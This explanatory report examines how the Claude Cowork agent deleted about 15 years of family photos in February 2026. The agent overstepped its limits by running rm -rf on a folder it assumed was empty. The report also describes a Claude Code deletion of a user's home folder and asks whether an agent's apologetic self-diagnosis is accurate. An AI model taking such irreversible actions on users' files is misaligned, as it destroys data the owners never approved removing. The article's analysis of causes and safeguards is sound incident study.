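# How Claude Cowork deleted a family's photos in February 2026

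## What is Claude Cowork, and what happens when it deletes a file?

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, reported that an AI program called Claude Cowork had deleted about 15 years of family photos while organizing his wife's desktop. Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature of iCloud, Apple's online storage service, that restored the photos, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

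Claude Cowork is a product of Anthropic, the AI company whose Claude models also power the Claude chatbot. Cowork can change a folder directly, so its mistakes can go beyond the bad advice a chatbot might give about one.

### How an agent works

Cowork is an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results. The model produces only text, as it does in a chatbot, but some of that text is a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and passes the result back as text, and the model then produces its next step. This cycle is usually called the "agentic loop", a term Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also uses. Anthropic documents it for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which is also the basis of Cowork.

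Take a user who types "tidy this folder":

1. The software sends the model the request, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model drafts a plan. Nothing it has received so far describes the contents of the folder, so the plan starts with finding out.
3. The model writes a command that lists the folder's contents, and the software runs it.
4. The output comes back as text: perhaps forty file names, most of them ending in .pdf or .png.
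5. The model continues from there. It writes a command that creates a folder for the PDFs, reads the result, writes another that moves the files, reads that result, and so on. The loop ends when the model produces a reply that contains no further request, such as a summary of the new folders.

Each pass through the loop is a turn. According to Anthropic, a question about which files are in a folder might take two or three turns, and a complex job can take dozens, without the user typing anything in between. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. After moving the PDFs, for example, an agent may use another turn to list the folder again and check whether they arrived.

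The model works only from text, which consists of the user's request and the output of earlier commands. On a long task, when this text approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

Wondering About AI's *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files* describes a run from early 2026 on a Downloads folder that had been filling up for years. The newsletter's author asked Cowork to group the files by type and suggest better names, then chose the folder to share in a dialog box. Cowork scanned the folder, reported 805 PNG images, 290 PDFs, 149 videos and many other files, proposed 11 main folders and waited for approval. It then moved the files in a few minutes, hundreds at a time. Later it proposed subfolders and renamed 17 documents and 50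 images. The author judged its suggestions about 70% accurate. Cowork asked for permission several times before it removed some old installers. The whole process took about 20 minutes of the author's attention.

### Cowork in early February 2026

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, an early version meant to show how people use a product and what needs fixing. It was a new tab in the Claude app for macOS, beside Chat and Code. At first only subscribers to the Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month, could use it. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got access on 16 January, Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, and Windows users on 10 February. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the deletion of the photos to 7 February, less than four weeks after the release, when Cowork still ran only on Macs.

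Claude Code, the older product, first ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. People soon used it for tasks other than programming. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, listing uses that range from vacation research to "recovering wedding photos from a hard drive". Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version that needed no terminal. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code itself. Cherny called it "early and raw".

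On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that Cowork was regular Claude Code with "a less intimidating default interface" and some protective settings already in place.

Anthropic's announcement offered Cowork to "anyone—not just developers", and its product page, *Claude Cowork*, said that "No technical background is required." Users could also leave it to work alone for long stretches. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) reports that some tasks in its tests ran for half an hour, an hour or sometimes longer without further instructions.

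Tidying files was one of the first uses Anthropic suggested for Cowork. In its tutorial, *Cowork, a research preview*, Anthropic invited readers to have Cowork organize their desktop and gave "Find identical photos and screenshots I can delete" as a sample request. In January, a Tech Brew reporter tried the desktop task for *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I'm finally at inbox zero* (2026). Cowork sorted the loose screenshots, PDFs and Word documents into separate folders and left the existing folders alone.

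In February 2026, Cowork ran its commands on the user's Mac. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, it now runs them on Anthropic's servers and reaches local files through the desktop app.

### Commands, scripts and the sandbox

A shell command is a typed instruction that the operating system carries out, usually without asking for confirmation. The shell is the program that reads the instruction. The command `mkdir Invoices` creates an Invoices folder, and `mv bill.pdf Invoices` moves the file bill.pdf into it. One command can replace many clicks. When Willison asked Cowork which of his unpublished blog drafts were nearly ready, it began with one command that searched a folder for every text document changed in the past 90 days, and found 46.

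The shell takes each line literally. Scripting OS X's *Terminal Primer* (2017), a guide by a Mac administrator, gives the example of someone who tries to delete a file named "My Important Document.txt" without putting the name in quotation marks. The shell treats the spaces as separators and instead deletes the files "My", "Important" and "Document.txt", if they exist. The guide also warns that `mv` overwrites any file of the same name at the destination, and that the old file cannot be recovered. Both are destructive actions, meaning they remove or overwrite data and are hard to undo.

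A script is a list of commands that the computer runs one after another. This one has three lines:

```
mkdir Invoices
mv *.pdf Invoices
rm -rf old_invoices
```

The first line creates a folder. The second moves every PDF into it, since the star stands for any name. The third deletes a folder called old_invoices. An agent can write a script like this and have the software run it as a single step of the loop. The model then receives the output after all three lines have run.

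A granted folder is a folder on the user's computer that the user has let the agent read and change. In *Using Cowork safely*, Anthropic told users that Claude could "read, write, and permanently delete" the files they shared.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and systems an agent's commands can reach. Cowork's sandbox was a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs its own operating system inside a real computer. Willison found that the Claude app used Apple's virtualization software to start a Linux system on the Mac. Felix Rieseberg (2026), an Anthropic engineer, wrote in the Hacker News discussion *Cowork* that only the folders a user selects appear inside this machine. The files in those folders are the user's real files, so any change made to them inside the sandbox also happens on the Mac.

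### The Trash and rm -rf

Suppose a Mac user drags a folder named Holiday, with 800 photos in it, from the desktop to the Trash. The photos stay on the disk. The Trash is itself a folder, normally hidden, and Finder, the Mac's file manager, has moved Holiday into it. The user can drag the folder back out. Apple's *Delete files and folders* explains that nothing in the Trash is deleted until the user empties it, and that the Mac shows a warning first by default. Folders from iCloud Drive, the part of iCloud that stores files, are an exception, because the Mac removes them from the Trash after 30 days. Otherwise, the user loses the photos this way only by making two mistakes, moving the folder to the Trash and then emptying the Trash.

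The command `rm -rf Holiday` deletes the folder `Holiday` in one step. The name `rm` is short for "remove". The `r` stands for "recursive" and extends the deletion to everything inside the folder, including folders within folders. The `f` stands for "force". According to Stanford's *Unix Reference*, a guide for the university's programming students, `rm -r` on the machines those students use asks for a "y" before it deletes each file, which is safe but tedious, and adding `f` removes these prompts. Most other Linux systems do not ask even without the `f`. Barrett (2012), in *Macintosh Terminal Pocket Guide*, advises caution with `rm -rf` because it "can wipe out many files quickly".

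The 800 photos never pass through the Trash. `rm -rf` deletes full and empty folders in the same way, whereas `rmdir` removes only empty ones. Running `rmdir` on the Holiday folder would return the error "Directory not empty" and leave the photos where they were.

Command-line guides often describe files deleted with `rm` as gone for good. Barrett adds that an "undelete" program can in theory recover them, but this may not work. The dependable way to get them back is from a copy stored elsewhere, and the kind of copy matters a great deal.

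### Sync and backup

iCloud Drive syncs files, which means it keeps the copies on several devices identical. A document saved on a laptop also appears on the owner's phone. When someone deletes a document from iCloud Drive, it disappears from every device on the same Apple account, as iDownloadBlog's *How to recover recently deleted files from your iCloud Drive* points out.

A backup is a separate, earlier copy that doesn't change when the original does. Macs come with a backup program, Time Machine, which saves copies to another disk. If Time Machine copies the Holiday folder on Monday and someone deletes the original on Wednesday, Monday's copy still holds the photos. A synced copy would lose them on Wednesday, or when the second device next went online.

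People often describe syncing as backup. SlashGear's *How To Retrieve Deleted Files From iCloud* says iCloud "backs up your data", then explains that deleting a file on one device deletes it on the others too. The confusion is understandable, because iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for a while. Apple's *Permanently remove deleted files on iCloud.com* describes a Recently Deleted folder that holds files deleted from any device in the last 30 days. A synced file therefore has some of the protection of a backup for 30 days after it is deleted, and then it is gone.

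## What happened on the computer, and how well is it established?

Nearly everything public about the deletion comes from one thread that Davidov posted on the social network X. The notes to Neil and Claude's *Fifteen Years in a Single Command*, a podcast episode about the case, give the thread's address. The number at the end of that address encodes the time of posting, which was 03:52 UTC on 7 February 2026 (the evening of 6 February in California). Davidov was still downloading the photos from iCloud when he wrote the thread, so the events were probably fresh in his mind.

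### Davidov's account

Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. On a Mac the desktop is an ordinary folder, so a user can give the agent access to it. While working, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, which are small files that Word and Excel create while a document is open and sometimes leave behind. Davidov agreed. The agent's next message to him was "oops", according to *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

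Davidov then said the agent "tried renaming and accidentally deleted a folder", as quoted by NDTV. The folder held all the photos his wife had taken with her camera over 15 years. He listed photos of the children and "their illustrations", friends' weddings and travel.

He also posted a screenshot of the agent's explanation. The longest quotation from it is in Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. The agent began with "I need to stop and be honest with you about something important" and admitted a mistake "while reorganizing the photos". A script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder", but the command had deleted the existing "photos" folder and everything in it.

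Davidov tried to recover the photos. They were not in the Trash, because the agent had deleted them with a terminal command. They were missing from iCloud too. *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* (Bennett, 2026), an article on the gaming and entertainment site Dexerto, quotes him as saying that iCloud had "already synced the new file structure". His wife did not have Time Machine, and disk recovery tools, which search a disk for the remains of deleted files, found nothing.

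He then called Apple. The support staff told him about an iCloud feature that keeps files for 30 days after they leave iCloud Drive, and when he posted, he was watching it load "tens of thousands of files". He ended by warning other users to keep Cowork away from anything that is hard to repair. He later added that his wife had forgiven him before he found a way to get the photos back.

None of the quoted posts gives a time for any of these steps. The dev.ua headline puts Davidov's near heart attack "a few minutes" after the request, and the podcast notes also have the photos disappearing within minutes, but these timings seem to be the writers' guesses. The podcast notes add that iCloud saved the files "with days to spare", which misleadingly suggests a narrow escape. Most of the 30 days remained unless Davidov waited weeks to call Apple, and nothing in his posts suggests he did.

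### What the agent's message is worth

The screenshot is the only public evidence from inside the session, and its claims are not equally reliable.

The claim about the command is the stronger one. When a model writes a script and has the software run it, both the script and its output are normally in the text the model works from, so it can reread the line that did the damage. The output alone would not have revealed the problem, since `rm -rf` prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent presumably noticed the loss in the result of a later step, such as a folder listing without the photos, and then went back to the script. If the task was long, the software might already have replaced the script with a summary, which would have given the agent less information. The quoted lines don't show whether this happened.

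The missing photos also fit the agent's claim that it ran `rm -rf`, since Davidov would have found the folder in the Trash if the agent had moved it there. But this is only weak support, because `mv` can also destroy a file without using the Trash, by overwriting it with another of the same name. The agent's message is the only direct evidence that it ran `rm -rf`.

The claim about what the script "thought" needs more caution. A script can't think a folder is empty, so the claim must refer to the model that wrote the script, and the model could have arrived at the same sentence in at least two ways. It may have written something like "remove the empty folder" before it ran the command, in which case its later message fairly reported a plan it could still read. Or it may have written no such plan, and later produced the explanation that best fitted a deleted folder and a script that made sense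 only if that folder was empty.

People explain their own slips in a similar way, and are sometimes wrong. A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by continuing the text it has received. So its statement about an empty folder is best read as a plausible hypothesis from a source that had seen the script. The confessional tone doesn't make it more reliable, since a model can apologize just as fluently for an error it has misdiagnosed.

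A case from two months earlier shows what better evidence looks like. Willison (2025) quoted a message that Claude wrote after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude had the log of the session to read, and its message reproduced the command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are ordinary project folders. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home folder, which holds nearly all of their files. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm the diagnosis from this line without relying on Claude's description. Davidov's screenshot, as quoted in the press, describes a command but doesn't show its full text.

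The message was still useful to Davidov because it identified the deleted folder, and its mention of `rm -rf` gave him a reason not to expect the photos in the Trash. By his account, the agent also reported the loss without being asked. If an agent had reported only that the desktop was now tidy, a user might not have opened the photo folder for months, by which time iCloud would have discarded its copies.

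### Where the reports disagree

The most important disagreement is over how the permission Davidov gave relates to the loss of the photos. NDTV reported that the agent deleted the photos "instead of cleaning up temporary files", which suggests it applied his approval to the wrong target. Davidov described a renaming that went wrong, and the agent wrote that it made the mistake while reorganizing the photos. Neither connected the photo folder with the Office files. The two deletions may have been separate steps or lines in one script. This matters for judging the safeguards, because if the steps were separate, Davidov may never have approved the command that removed the photos.

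Bennett's article opens with an AI tool that "chose to delete" the photos. Both Davidov and the agent described an accident.

Some reports also exaggerated what was lost. Briefly's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, an aggregator's summary of the Futurism article, preserves an earlier headline in which the agent erases the wife's "Life's Work". Futurism has since changed this to "Cherished Family Photos". The earlier wording suggests a professional photographer or artist who lost a career's output, but nothing in Davidov's posts supports that. The word "illustrations" may have added to the confusion. Bennett writes of the wife's "important family photos and illustrations", but Davidov was listing the children and "their illustrations", which dev.ua translates as the children's drawings. Landymore also turns the 15 years into "nearly two decades".

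Nick Davidov and his wife, Marina, said in an interview with Mitra (2025) that they run a venture capital firm together. NDTV correctly calls him a venture capitalist, while Landymore and Bennett both call him a developer. He may well be able to program, but readers who see "developer" might picture someone testing a programming tool on a spare machine, when he was using a product for the general public on a family computer.

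That computer was almost certainly a Mac, although Landymore calls it a PC in both the headline and the text. Cowork did not yet run on Windows when Davidov posted his thread, and he mentions Time Machine, which exists only on Macs.

The number of files is less clear. NDTV gives "over 15,000" photos, and the podcast notes repeat 15,000. Davidov wrote of "tens of thousands of files", in a passage that NDTV itself quotes, and Bennett reports that he saved almost 27,000. Those last two figures are consistent. None of the quoted posts contains the number 15,000. It could be a slip for 15 years, but that is a guess. Some of the gap may come from what was counted. A camera can save two files for each picture, and the iCloud feature may also have returned other files removed from iCloud Drive in the previous month. Even if all 27,000 files were photos, that would be about five a day over 15 years,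 which is ordinary for a family. It is safest to say that Davidov recovered about 27,000 files, and that nobody has published a count of the photos in the folder before the deletion.

The computer had no Time Machine backup, although NDTV reported that Time Machine "failed". Bennett quotes Davidov as saying "She didn't have Time Machine", and dev.ua also reports that it was not set up.

Landymore also describes the iCloud feature as a way to restore "an earlier backup point", which sounds like returning the whole computer to its state on a previous day. Davidov described a narrower feature that retrieves files that were no longer in iCloud Drive.

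The articles differ even in their direct quotations of Davidov. Landymore and Bennett quote him warning people not to let Cowork "into your actual file system", while NDTV has "cowork with your actual file system", so at least one of the quotations is inexact. NDTV also quotes him as calling the experience "harrowing", but that word appears in none of the posts that the articles quote. These differences don't change the story, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any one post.

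### One witness, several reports

The case is less well confirmed than the number of articles suggests. NDTV published its report on Sunday 8 February, according to its coverage index, *Claude Cowork Ai*. NDTV, dev.ua and Landymore all worked from Davidov's posts. Bennett, writing on 16 February, relied at least partly on Futurism, and Briefly only summarized it. None of these articles mentions an interview with Davidov, his wife or Apple's support staff. A mistake in the original thread would have passed into all of them.

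The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, adds no independent account of the deletion. Its entry on the case, Incident 1441, lists only the NDTV article and repeats NDTV's version, in which the agent deleted the photos instead of the temporary files. The entry dates the incident to 7 February. That matches the date of Davidov's thread in UTC, but it was still the 6th in California when he posted, and the deletion came earlier. The entry's title and description use the words "allegedly" and "alleged". *AI Incident Roundup*, by the database's editor (Atherton, 2026), covers 109 incidents added to the database between February and April 2026, some of them years old. It describes the entries as "a snapshot of what has been reported in the public record". An incident number therefore shows that someone reported a case and an editor found it relevant, but not that anyone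 examined the computer.

There are still good reasons to believe the main story. Its details are specific, and several of them match what other sources document:

- The recovery fits the way iCloud works. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* gives the same limit of 30 days.
- The task was a normal one. Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* demonstrates the same job, and its sample result includes the removal of four empty folders. An agent that deletes a folder it takes to be empty is doing something Anthropic's own example presents as part of tidying up.
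- Other users had reported similar losses. The deletion that Willison quoted involved the same command and Claude Code, the product on which Anthropic built Cowork.

Davidov also had no evident grudge against AI agents. *DVC replaces analysts with AI and LPs, launches $75M Series A/B fund* (2025) describes how the Davidovs' firm, which backs AI startups, replaced its analysts with its own AI agents and a network of 170 investors. That background gives his warning about an agent some weight, as does the fact that the story is embarrassing for him. It is very likely that Cowork deleted the folder and that iCloud returned a large number of files, but how the deletion came about is much less certain.

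### What is missing from the public record

Anthropic appears to have made no public statement about the case. Web and news searches found none, and no article includes a comment from the company. The searches also found no later post in which Davidov corrects his account or adds technical details, although X is hard to search from outside the platform.

Nobody has published the name of the folder that Davidov gave Cowork access to. Given the sandbox limits that Rieseberg of Anthropic described, the photos must have been somewhere inside that folder. It could have been the desktop, with the photo folder on it, or something larger, such as the whole home folder. If it was larger than the desktop, the agent had access to far more than the task required.

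The model version is also unknown, so no one can rerun the task under the same conditions. Cowork is a product that runs one of Anthropic's Claude models, although Landymore and Bennett call it a "model". Anthropic's desktop example names Opus 4.5, but Davidov may have used a different model.

The exact wording of Davidov's instruction might show whether he mentioned the photos. He told readers that he had asked the agent to organize the desktop, which may be his full instruction or a summary of it. The text of the permission request would reveal more, because what Davidov could have known when he agreed depends on it. The request may have been a deletion prompt, which Cowork shows before it permanently deletes files, or a question that the model wrote in the chat. It may have listed file names or contained only the phrase "temporary Office files".

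It's also unclear whether every photo came back. Davidov posted while the download was still running, and the later figure of almost 27,000 is the number of files he saved. Without a list of the folder's contents from before the deletion, it's impossible to tell from that number whether anything is still missing. None of the articles reports that he or his wife checked.

The most useful missing item is the command log, which records each command and its output. It would show the full path the agent gave to `rm -rf`, whether an earlier command had listed that folder's contents, and whether the script had first created or renamed another folder. The agent's phrase "your existing 'photos' directory" suggests there may have been a second folder, perhaps with a similar name, but does not establish that there was one.

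## How can organizing folders delete a full one?

According to the agent's message, its script ran `rm -rf` on a folder that it thought was empty. No command log is public, so any explanation of how this happened on the Davidovs' computer is inference. The general error is that an agent acts on an unchecked assumption about what is on the disk, using a command that deletes a folder whether or not it is empty.

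If an agent moves the contents of six old folders into two new ones, six empty folders remain, and most users would want them gone. The safest way to check whether a folder is empty is to list its contents just before removing it. But an agent can also infer that it is empty from its own earlier commands, if it has just created the folder or moved everything out of it. This inference is usually correct, but it fails when an earlier command did something other than what the model predicted.

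If a folder believed to be empty still has files in it, `rmdir` fails, but `rm -rf` deletes the folder and everything inside. When the folder really is empty, both commands give the same result, so a script can remove hundreds of empty folders with `rm -rf` before anyone notices that it never checked whether they were empty.

A practical reason to use `rm -rf` anyway is that it removes folders that look empty but contain a hidden file, while `rmdir` doesn't. Finder often leaves such a file, named `.DS_Store`, in a folder to record how the folder's window should look. It is unknown whether this played any part in Davidov's case.

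Scripts add to the risk. An agent that runs one command at a time sees the result of a move before it writes the deletion. If it puts both commands in one script, it has to assume when it writes the deletion that the move will empty the folder. If the move fails, the shell by default still runs the deletion.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. They concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command does to files. In one report, a user asked Claude to remove a folder only if it was empty, and Claude deleted a full one with `rm -rf`.

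### A worked example

This example is invented. A desktop holds a folder named `photos` with 20,000 files in it. The agent has given its new folders capitalized names, such as Documents and Screenshots, and wants the photo folder to match. It writes three lines:

```
mkdir Photos
mv photos/* Photos/
rm -rf photos
```

The plan is to create a new folder, move every file into it and remove the old folder. This works if the disk treats `photos` and `Photos` as different names, but a Mac disk normally treats them as the same.

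| After this line | If the names are different | If the names are the same |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `photos`: 20,000 files | `photos`: 20,000 files |
| `mkdir Photos` | `photos`: 20,000 files; `Photos`: empty | `photos`: 20,000 files |
| `mv photos/* Photos/` | `photos`: empty; `Photos`: 20,000 files | `photos`: 20,000 files |
| `rm -rf photos` | `Photos`: 20,000 files | no folder and no files |

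On the Mac disk, the first line fails with the error "File exists", because a folder by that name already exists. Many scripts use `mkdir -p` instead, which gives no error when the folder exists.

In the second line, the shell replaces the star with the names of all 20,000 files and passes them to `mv`. The first file might be `photos/IMG_0001.jpg`, which `mv` should move to `Photos/IMG_0001.jpg`, but both paths refer to the same location. Depending on its version, `mv` either prints an error or does nothing, and every file stays where it was.

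The third line then deletes the only photo folder there is.

The output might contain thousands of errors from `mv`, or none, since scripts often discard error messages to keep the output short. Even if the model saw every error, it would be too late to save the files.

An even shorter script can do the same damage. Suppose the agent creates `Photos` for some loose pictures, then changes its plan and removes the folder again:

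```
mkdir -p Photos
rm -rf Photos
```

The second line is meant to delete an empty folder that the agent made. If the disk ignores letter case, `mkdir -p` creates nothing, and the second line deletes the user's 20,000 files.

### Letter case on a Mac

Apple's *File system formats available in Disk Utility on Mac* lists four versions of APFS, the standard format for Mac disks. Only the two labeled "Case-sensitive" treat "Homework" and "HOMEWORK" as different folders. Apple recommends plain APFS for anyone who doesn't need encryption or case sensitivity.

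*Use 'git mv' to record filename case changes in Git* explains that A.TXT and a.txt refer to the same file on a Mac, but that the disk records the name as the user typed it. A folder can therefore appear as `photos` in every listing, and a command that uses `Photos` will still reach it.

Nobody has published the disk format of the Davidovs' Mac, but the disk probably ignored letter case. Local disks do so on "the vast majority of systems", according to a post in *File Provider*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

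People make this mistake too. *File system case sensitivity?* (2020), a question on Apple's support forum, describes a Mac user who transferred a file whose name apparently differed from an existing one only in its capitals. The folder seemed to contain both files, but when the user deleted one, both disappeared.

In February 2026, Cowork ran its commands inside a Linux virtual machine, and Linux normally treats `photos` and `Photos` as different names. But the photos were on the Mac's disk, and a folder shared from a Mac can ignore letter case even when a Linux program opens it. JDriven's *Docker volumes & case insensitive directories* (2019) demonstrates this with Docker, a program that runs Linux software on Macs in a similar way. Other folders in the same Linux system still distinguish case. An older Docker manual, *File system sharing (osxfs)*, describes the same behavior. Microsoft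 documents that ordinary Windows drives also ignore case by default when Windows' built-in Linux system uses them.

According to Docker, its sharing software has since become stricter, and programs must now match the original capitalization of a shared file's name. If a file named `test` exists, trying to open or create `Test` fails with "No such file or directory".

It is unclear which behavior Cowork's shared folders had, but the three-line script deletes the photos either way. Under the stricter rule, `mkdir Photos` fails, `mv` fails because there is no folder named `Photos`, and `rm -rf photos` deletes the original folder because the spelling matches. The two-line script deletes the photos only if the shared folder ignores case, because under the stricter rule there is no `Photos` folder for `rm -rf Photos` to delete.

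The Linux environment may also make the mistake more likely. When Willison tested Cowork, his folder of drafts appeared to the agent as `/sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts`. On a Mac, the path to a user's own files normally starts with `/Users`. The Linux path and commands give little sign that one folder follows a Mac rule. The "mnt" in the path is a weak hint, since it is a conventional name for storage attached from elsewhere.

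Programmers who move projects between the two systems know the problem. *Git is case-sensitive and your filesystem may not be* describes a project with folders named DasBlog and dasblog. Linux kept them separate, but Macs and Windows computers merged them. When only the capitals in a folder's name need to change, the post recommends renaming the folder to a temporary name first, then to the new name.

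### Has letter case caused an agent to delete files?

Searches found no documented deletion caused by letter case. Zhong and colleagues' published list of reports includes many deletions, but none is described as having this cause. The two entries that involve letter case are both security flaws in Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor protected certain settings files by name, and an attacker could get around the protection by changing the capitalization.

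This absence is only weak evidence against the explanation. Many of the descriptions include the command and the loss but not why the command acted on the wrong target. A user who finds a folder missing would have to know the rule about letter case to suspect that it was the cause.

The closest documented example involves ordinary software, the note-taking app Obsidian. In the forum thread *Sync does not handle Case Differences in Path/Filename*, users discuss files that its sync service deleted. According to one reply, the service has no separate rename operation, so it deletes the files under the old name and downloads them under the new one, which causes trouble when "Notes" and "notes" are the same folder. The invented script also replaces renaming with separate steps, one of which is deletion.

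Names can also cause the opposite problem, where an agent creates a duplicate folder by mistake. In *Cursor created duplicate directories with different Unicode apostrophe, causing silent write failures*, Cursor's support staff confirmed that the model had replaced a curly apostrophe in a folder's name with a straight one. A Mac treats these as different characters, so the agent created a second folder that looked almost identical to the first. This can't be what happened to Davidov, because the name "photos" has no apostrophe, but it shows how an agent can be wrong about whether two names refer to one folder.

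Some circumstantial evidence supports the letter-case explanation for Davidov's loss. In Anthropic's desktop example, Cowork sorts the files into five folders with capitalized names, including "Photos". In the message Landymore quotes, the agent calls the deleted folder "photos", with a lowercase p. If Cowork tried to create its usual "Photos" folder on a desktop that already had a `photos` folder, the two names would have collided. But nobody has shown that Cowork created a folder named "Photos" in that session.

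### Other possible causes

Two statements can help compare the explanations. The agent wrote that it thought the script's target was a "separate empty folder", and NDTV quotes Davidov as writing "Turns out it tried renaming". The statements may not be independent, since "turns out" suggests that Davidov learned this from the agent. If the agent misdiagnosed its own error, he probably repeated the mistake.

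A mix-up over letter case is consistent with both statements. The agent would have believed that `Photos` and `photos` were separate folders and that one was empty, and changing `photos` to `Photos` is a renaming.

**A failed move, followed by cleanup.** The move can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with letter case:

```
mv photos/* Pictures/Family/
rm -rf photos
```

If the folder `Pictures/Family` doesn't exist, `mv` moves nothing, and the next line deletes the originals. A full disk could stop the move partway, leaving some photos safe in the new folder and the rest in the old one.

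This fits Davidov's statement, because `mv` is the command for both moving and renaming. It also explains why the agent expected the folder to be empty. The word "separate" is harder to explain. In this version the agent had just tried to empty `photos`, the user's original folder, so it would more naturally have written that it deleted the old folder before the move was complete.

A wrong path could have caused the deletion. The agent may have created an empty `photos` folder inside a working folder, perhaps `sorted/photos`, and later tried to remove it with a command such as `rm -rf photos`. That command deletes the `photos` folder in the shell's current folder. If the script failed to enter `sorted` first, the command would delete the `photos` folder on the desktop instead.

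This explanation fits "separate empty folder" as well as letter case does, because there would have been two folders. It also has precedents. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code's shell was no longer in the right subfolder after an interruption, so it ran `rm -rf *` in the project's main folder. Explaining Davidov's statement requires an extra assumption, for example that the agent removed an empty folder named `photos` so it could give that name to a newly sorted folder.

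The files could also have been deleted through a link, a small file that points to another folder, but this is less likely. Running `rm -rf` on a link removes only the link. A command that follows the link can delete the real files, but it would normally leave the real folder in place, empty. The agent reported that the folder was gone as well as its contents.

**Files held only in iCloud.** To save space, a Mac can keep a file's contents in iCloud and leave only a placeholder on the disk. A folder full of placeholders can look empty when a program measures its size. On older versions of macOS, the placeholders were hidden files, so an ordinary listing could show nothing.

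The photo folder was evidently in iCloud Drive, since Davidov recovered the files from there. According to dev.ua, disk recovery software found nothing. This is only weak evidence that the files were never on the disk, because the solid-state drives in modern Macs usually clear deleted data soon after deletion, leaving nothing for the software to recover.

This explanation has a precedent. Another report in the list by Zhong and colleagues describes how Cowork copied empty iCloud placeholders and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. If this had happened to Davidov, there should have been a second folder full of empty copies, but none of his quoted posts mentions one. Placeholders could still explain why the agent thought the folder was empty, but not why it thought the folder was separate from the user's photos or how the renaming was involved.

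The causes can also combine. An agent might have mistaken one folder for another and then found nothing in a listing because the files were in iCloud. An agent can also destroy files because it is wrong about something other than a folder. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a renaming script written for one shell ran in another.

The letter-case and wrong-path explanations fit the two statements best. The letter-case explanation needs fewer assumptions about the renaming, but there are documented cases of agents making the wrong-path mistake. In the command log, a "File exists" error for `Photos` shortly before the deletion would suggest a letter-case problem, while a failed attempt to enter another folder would suggest a wrong path.

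## Why did the sandbox and the permission prompt not stop it?

A user might have expected Cowork's sandbox and permission prompt to prevent the loss, since Cowork ran its commands in the sandbox and asked for permission before deleting files. As far as anyone knows, the sandbox worked as Anthropic designed it, but that design did not protect files in the folder Cowork had been given access to. The permission prompt is harder to judge because nobody has established what Davidov's approval allowed.

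### What the sandbox protected

On launch day, Willison inferred from the Linux path of his drafts folder that Cowork had mounted the folder inside a closed environment, and that users could therefore trust it not to reach anything else. Mounting a folder makes it available at a path in another system without copying the files. *Inside Claude Cowork*, Pluto Security's spring 2026 analysis of the app, includes logs that show Cowork mounting a Mac desktop at `/Users/username/Desktop` as `/sessions/<name>/mnt/Desktop` in the virtual machine.

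Suppose the agent deletes a photo from that desktop:

1. It runs `rm` on the photo's Linux path.
2. The Linux system recognizes that the path belongs to a shared folder and passes the request to macOS, through a file-sharing system called VirtioFS.
3. macOS removes the photo from the real desktop.

The virtual machine never had its own copy of the photo, so resetting it doesn't bring the photo back. If the agent tried to delete the user's Documents folder instead, the command would find nothing, because the virtual machine has no path to that folder.

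When the agent deleted the photos, its program was almost certainly running inside a virtual machine where only the folders the user had selected were visible. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, written by a security practitioner, found this design by examining the app's files and its logs from January and February 2026. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, confirmed it for the first version of Cowork, except that a settings folder named `.claude` was visible too. It also acknowledged that a compromised Claude "could still damage what's inside the workspace folder". An ordinary mistake can do the same damage without an attacker.

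In December 2025, a command ending in `~/`, the user's home folder, deleted most of the files on a Claude Code user's Mac. In Cowork, `~/` would have pointed to the home folder of a temporary Linux user, so most of the Mac's files would have survived. But according to the paths that Willison and the *Review* recorded, Cowork mounted the granted folder inside that temporary home folder. Unless something else stopped it, the command would still have deleted the user's files in the granted folder.

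The sandbox also restricted the agent's internet access to 22 domains and kept the user's passwords outside the virtual machine. These measures make it harder to steal data, but they don't prevent the agent from deleting a local folder, which requires neither internet access nor a password.

The sandbox may even have kept the agent from deleting the files more safely. If Davidov granted access only to the desktop, the agent could not have moved anything to the Trash, which is outside that folder.

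Anthropic later changed the design. Its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a version in which the agent program runs directly on the user's computer and edits files in the granted folders there, while shell commands still run in the virtual machine. Anthropic made the change because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Organizations that had joined during the research preview stayed on the older design for a while. The overview therefore doesn't reliably describe how Cowork worked in February, and neither do descriptions of the current version, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

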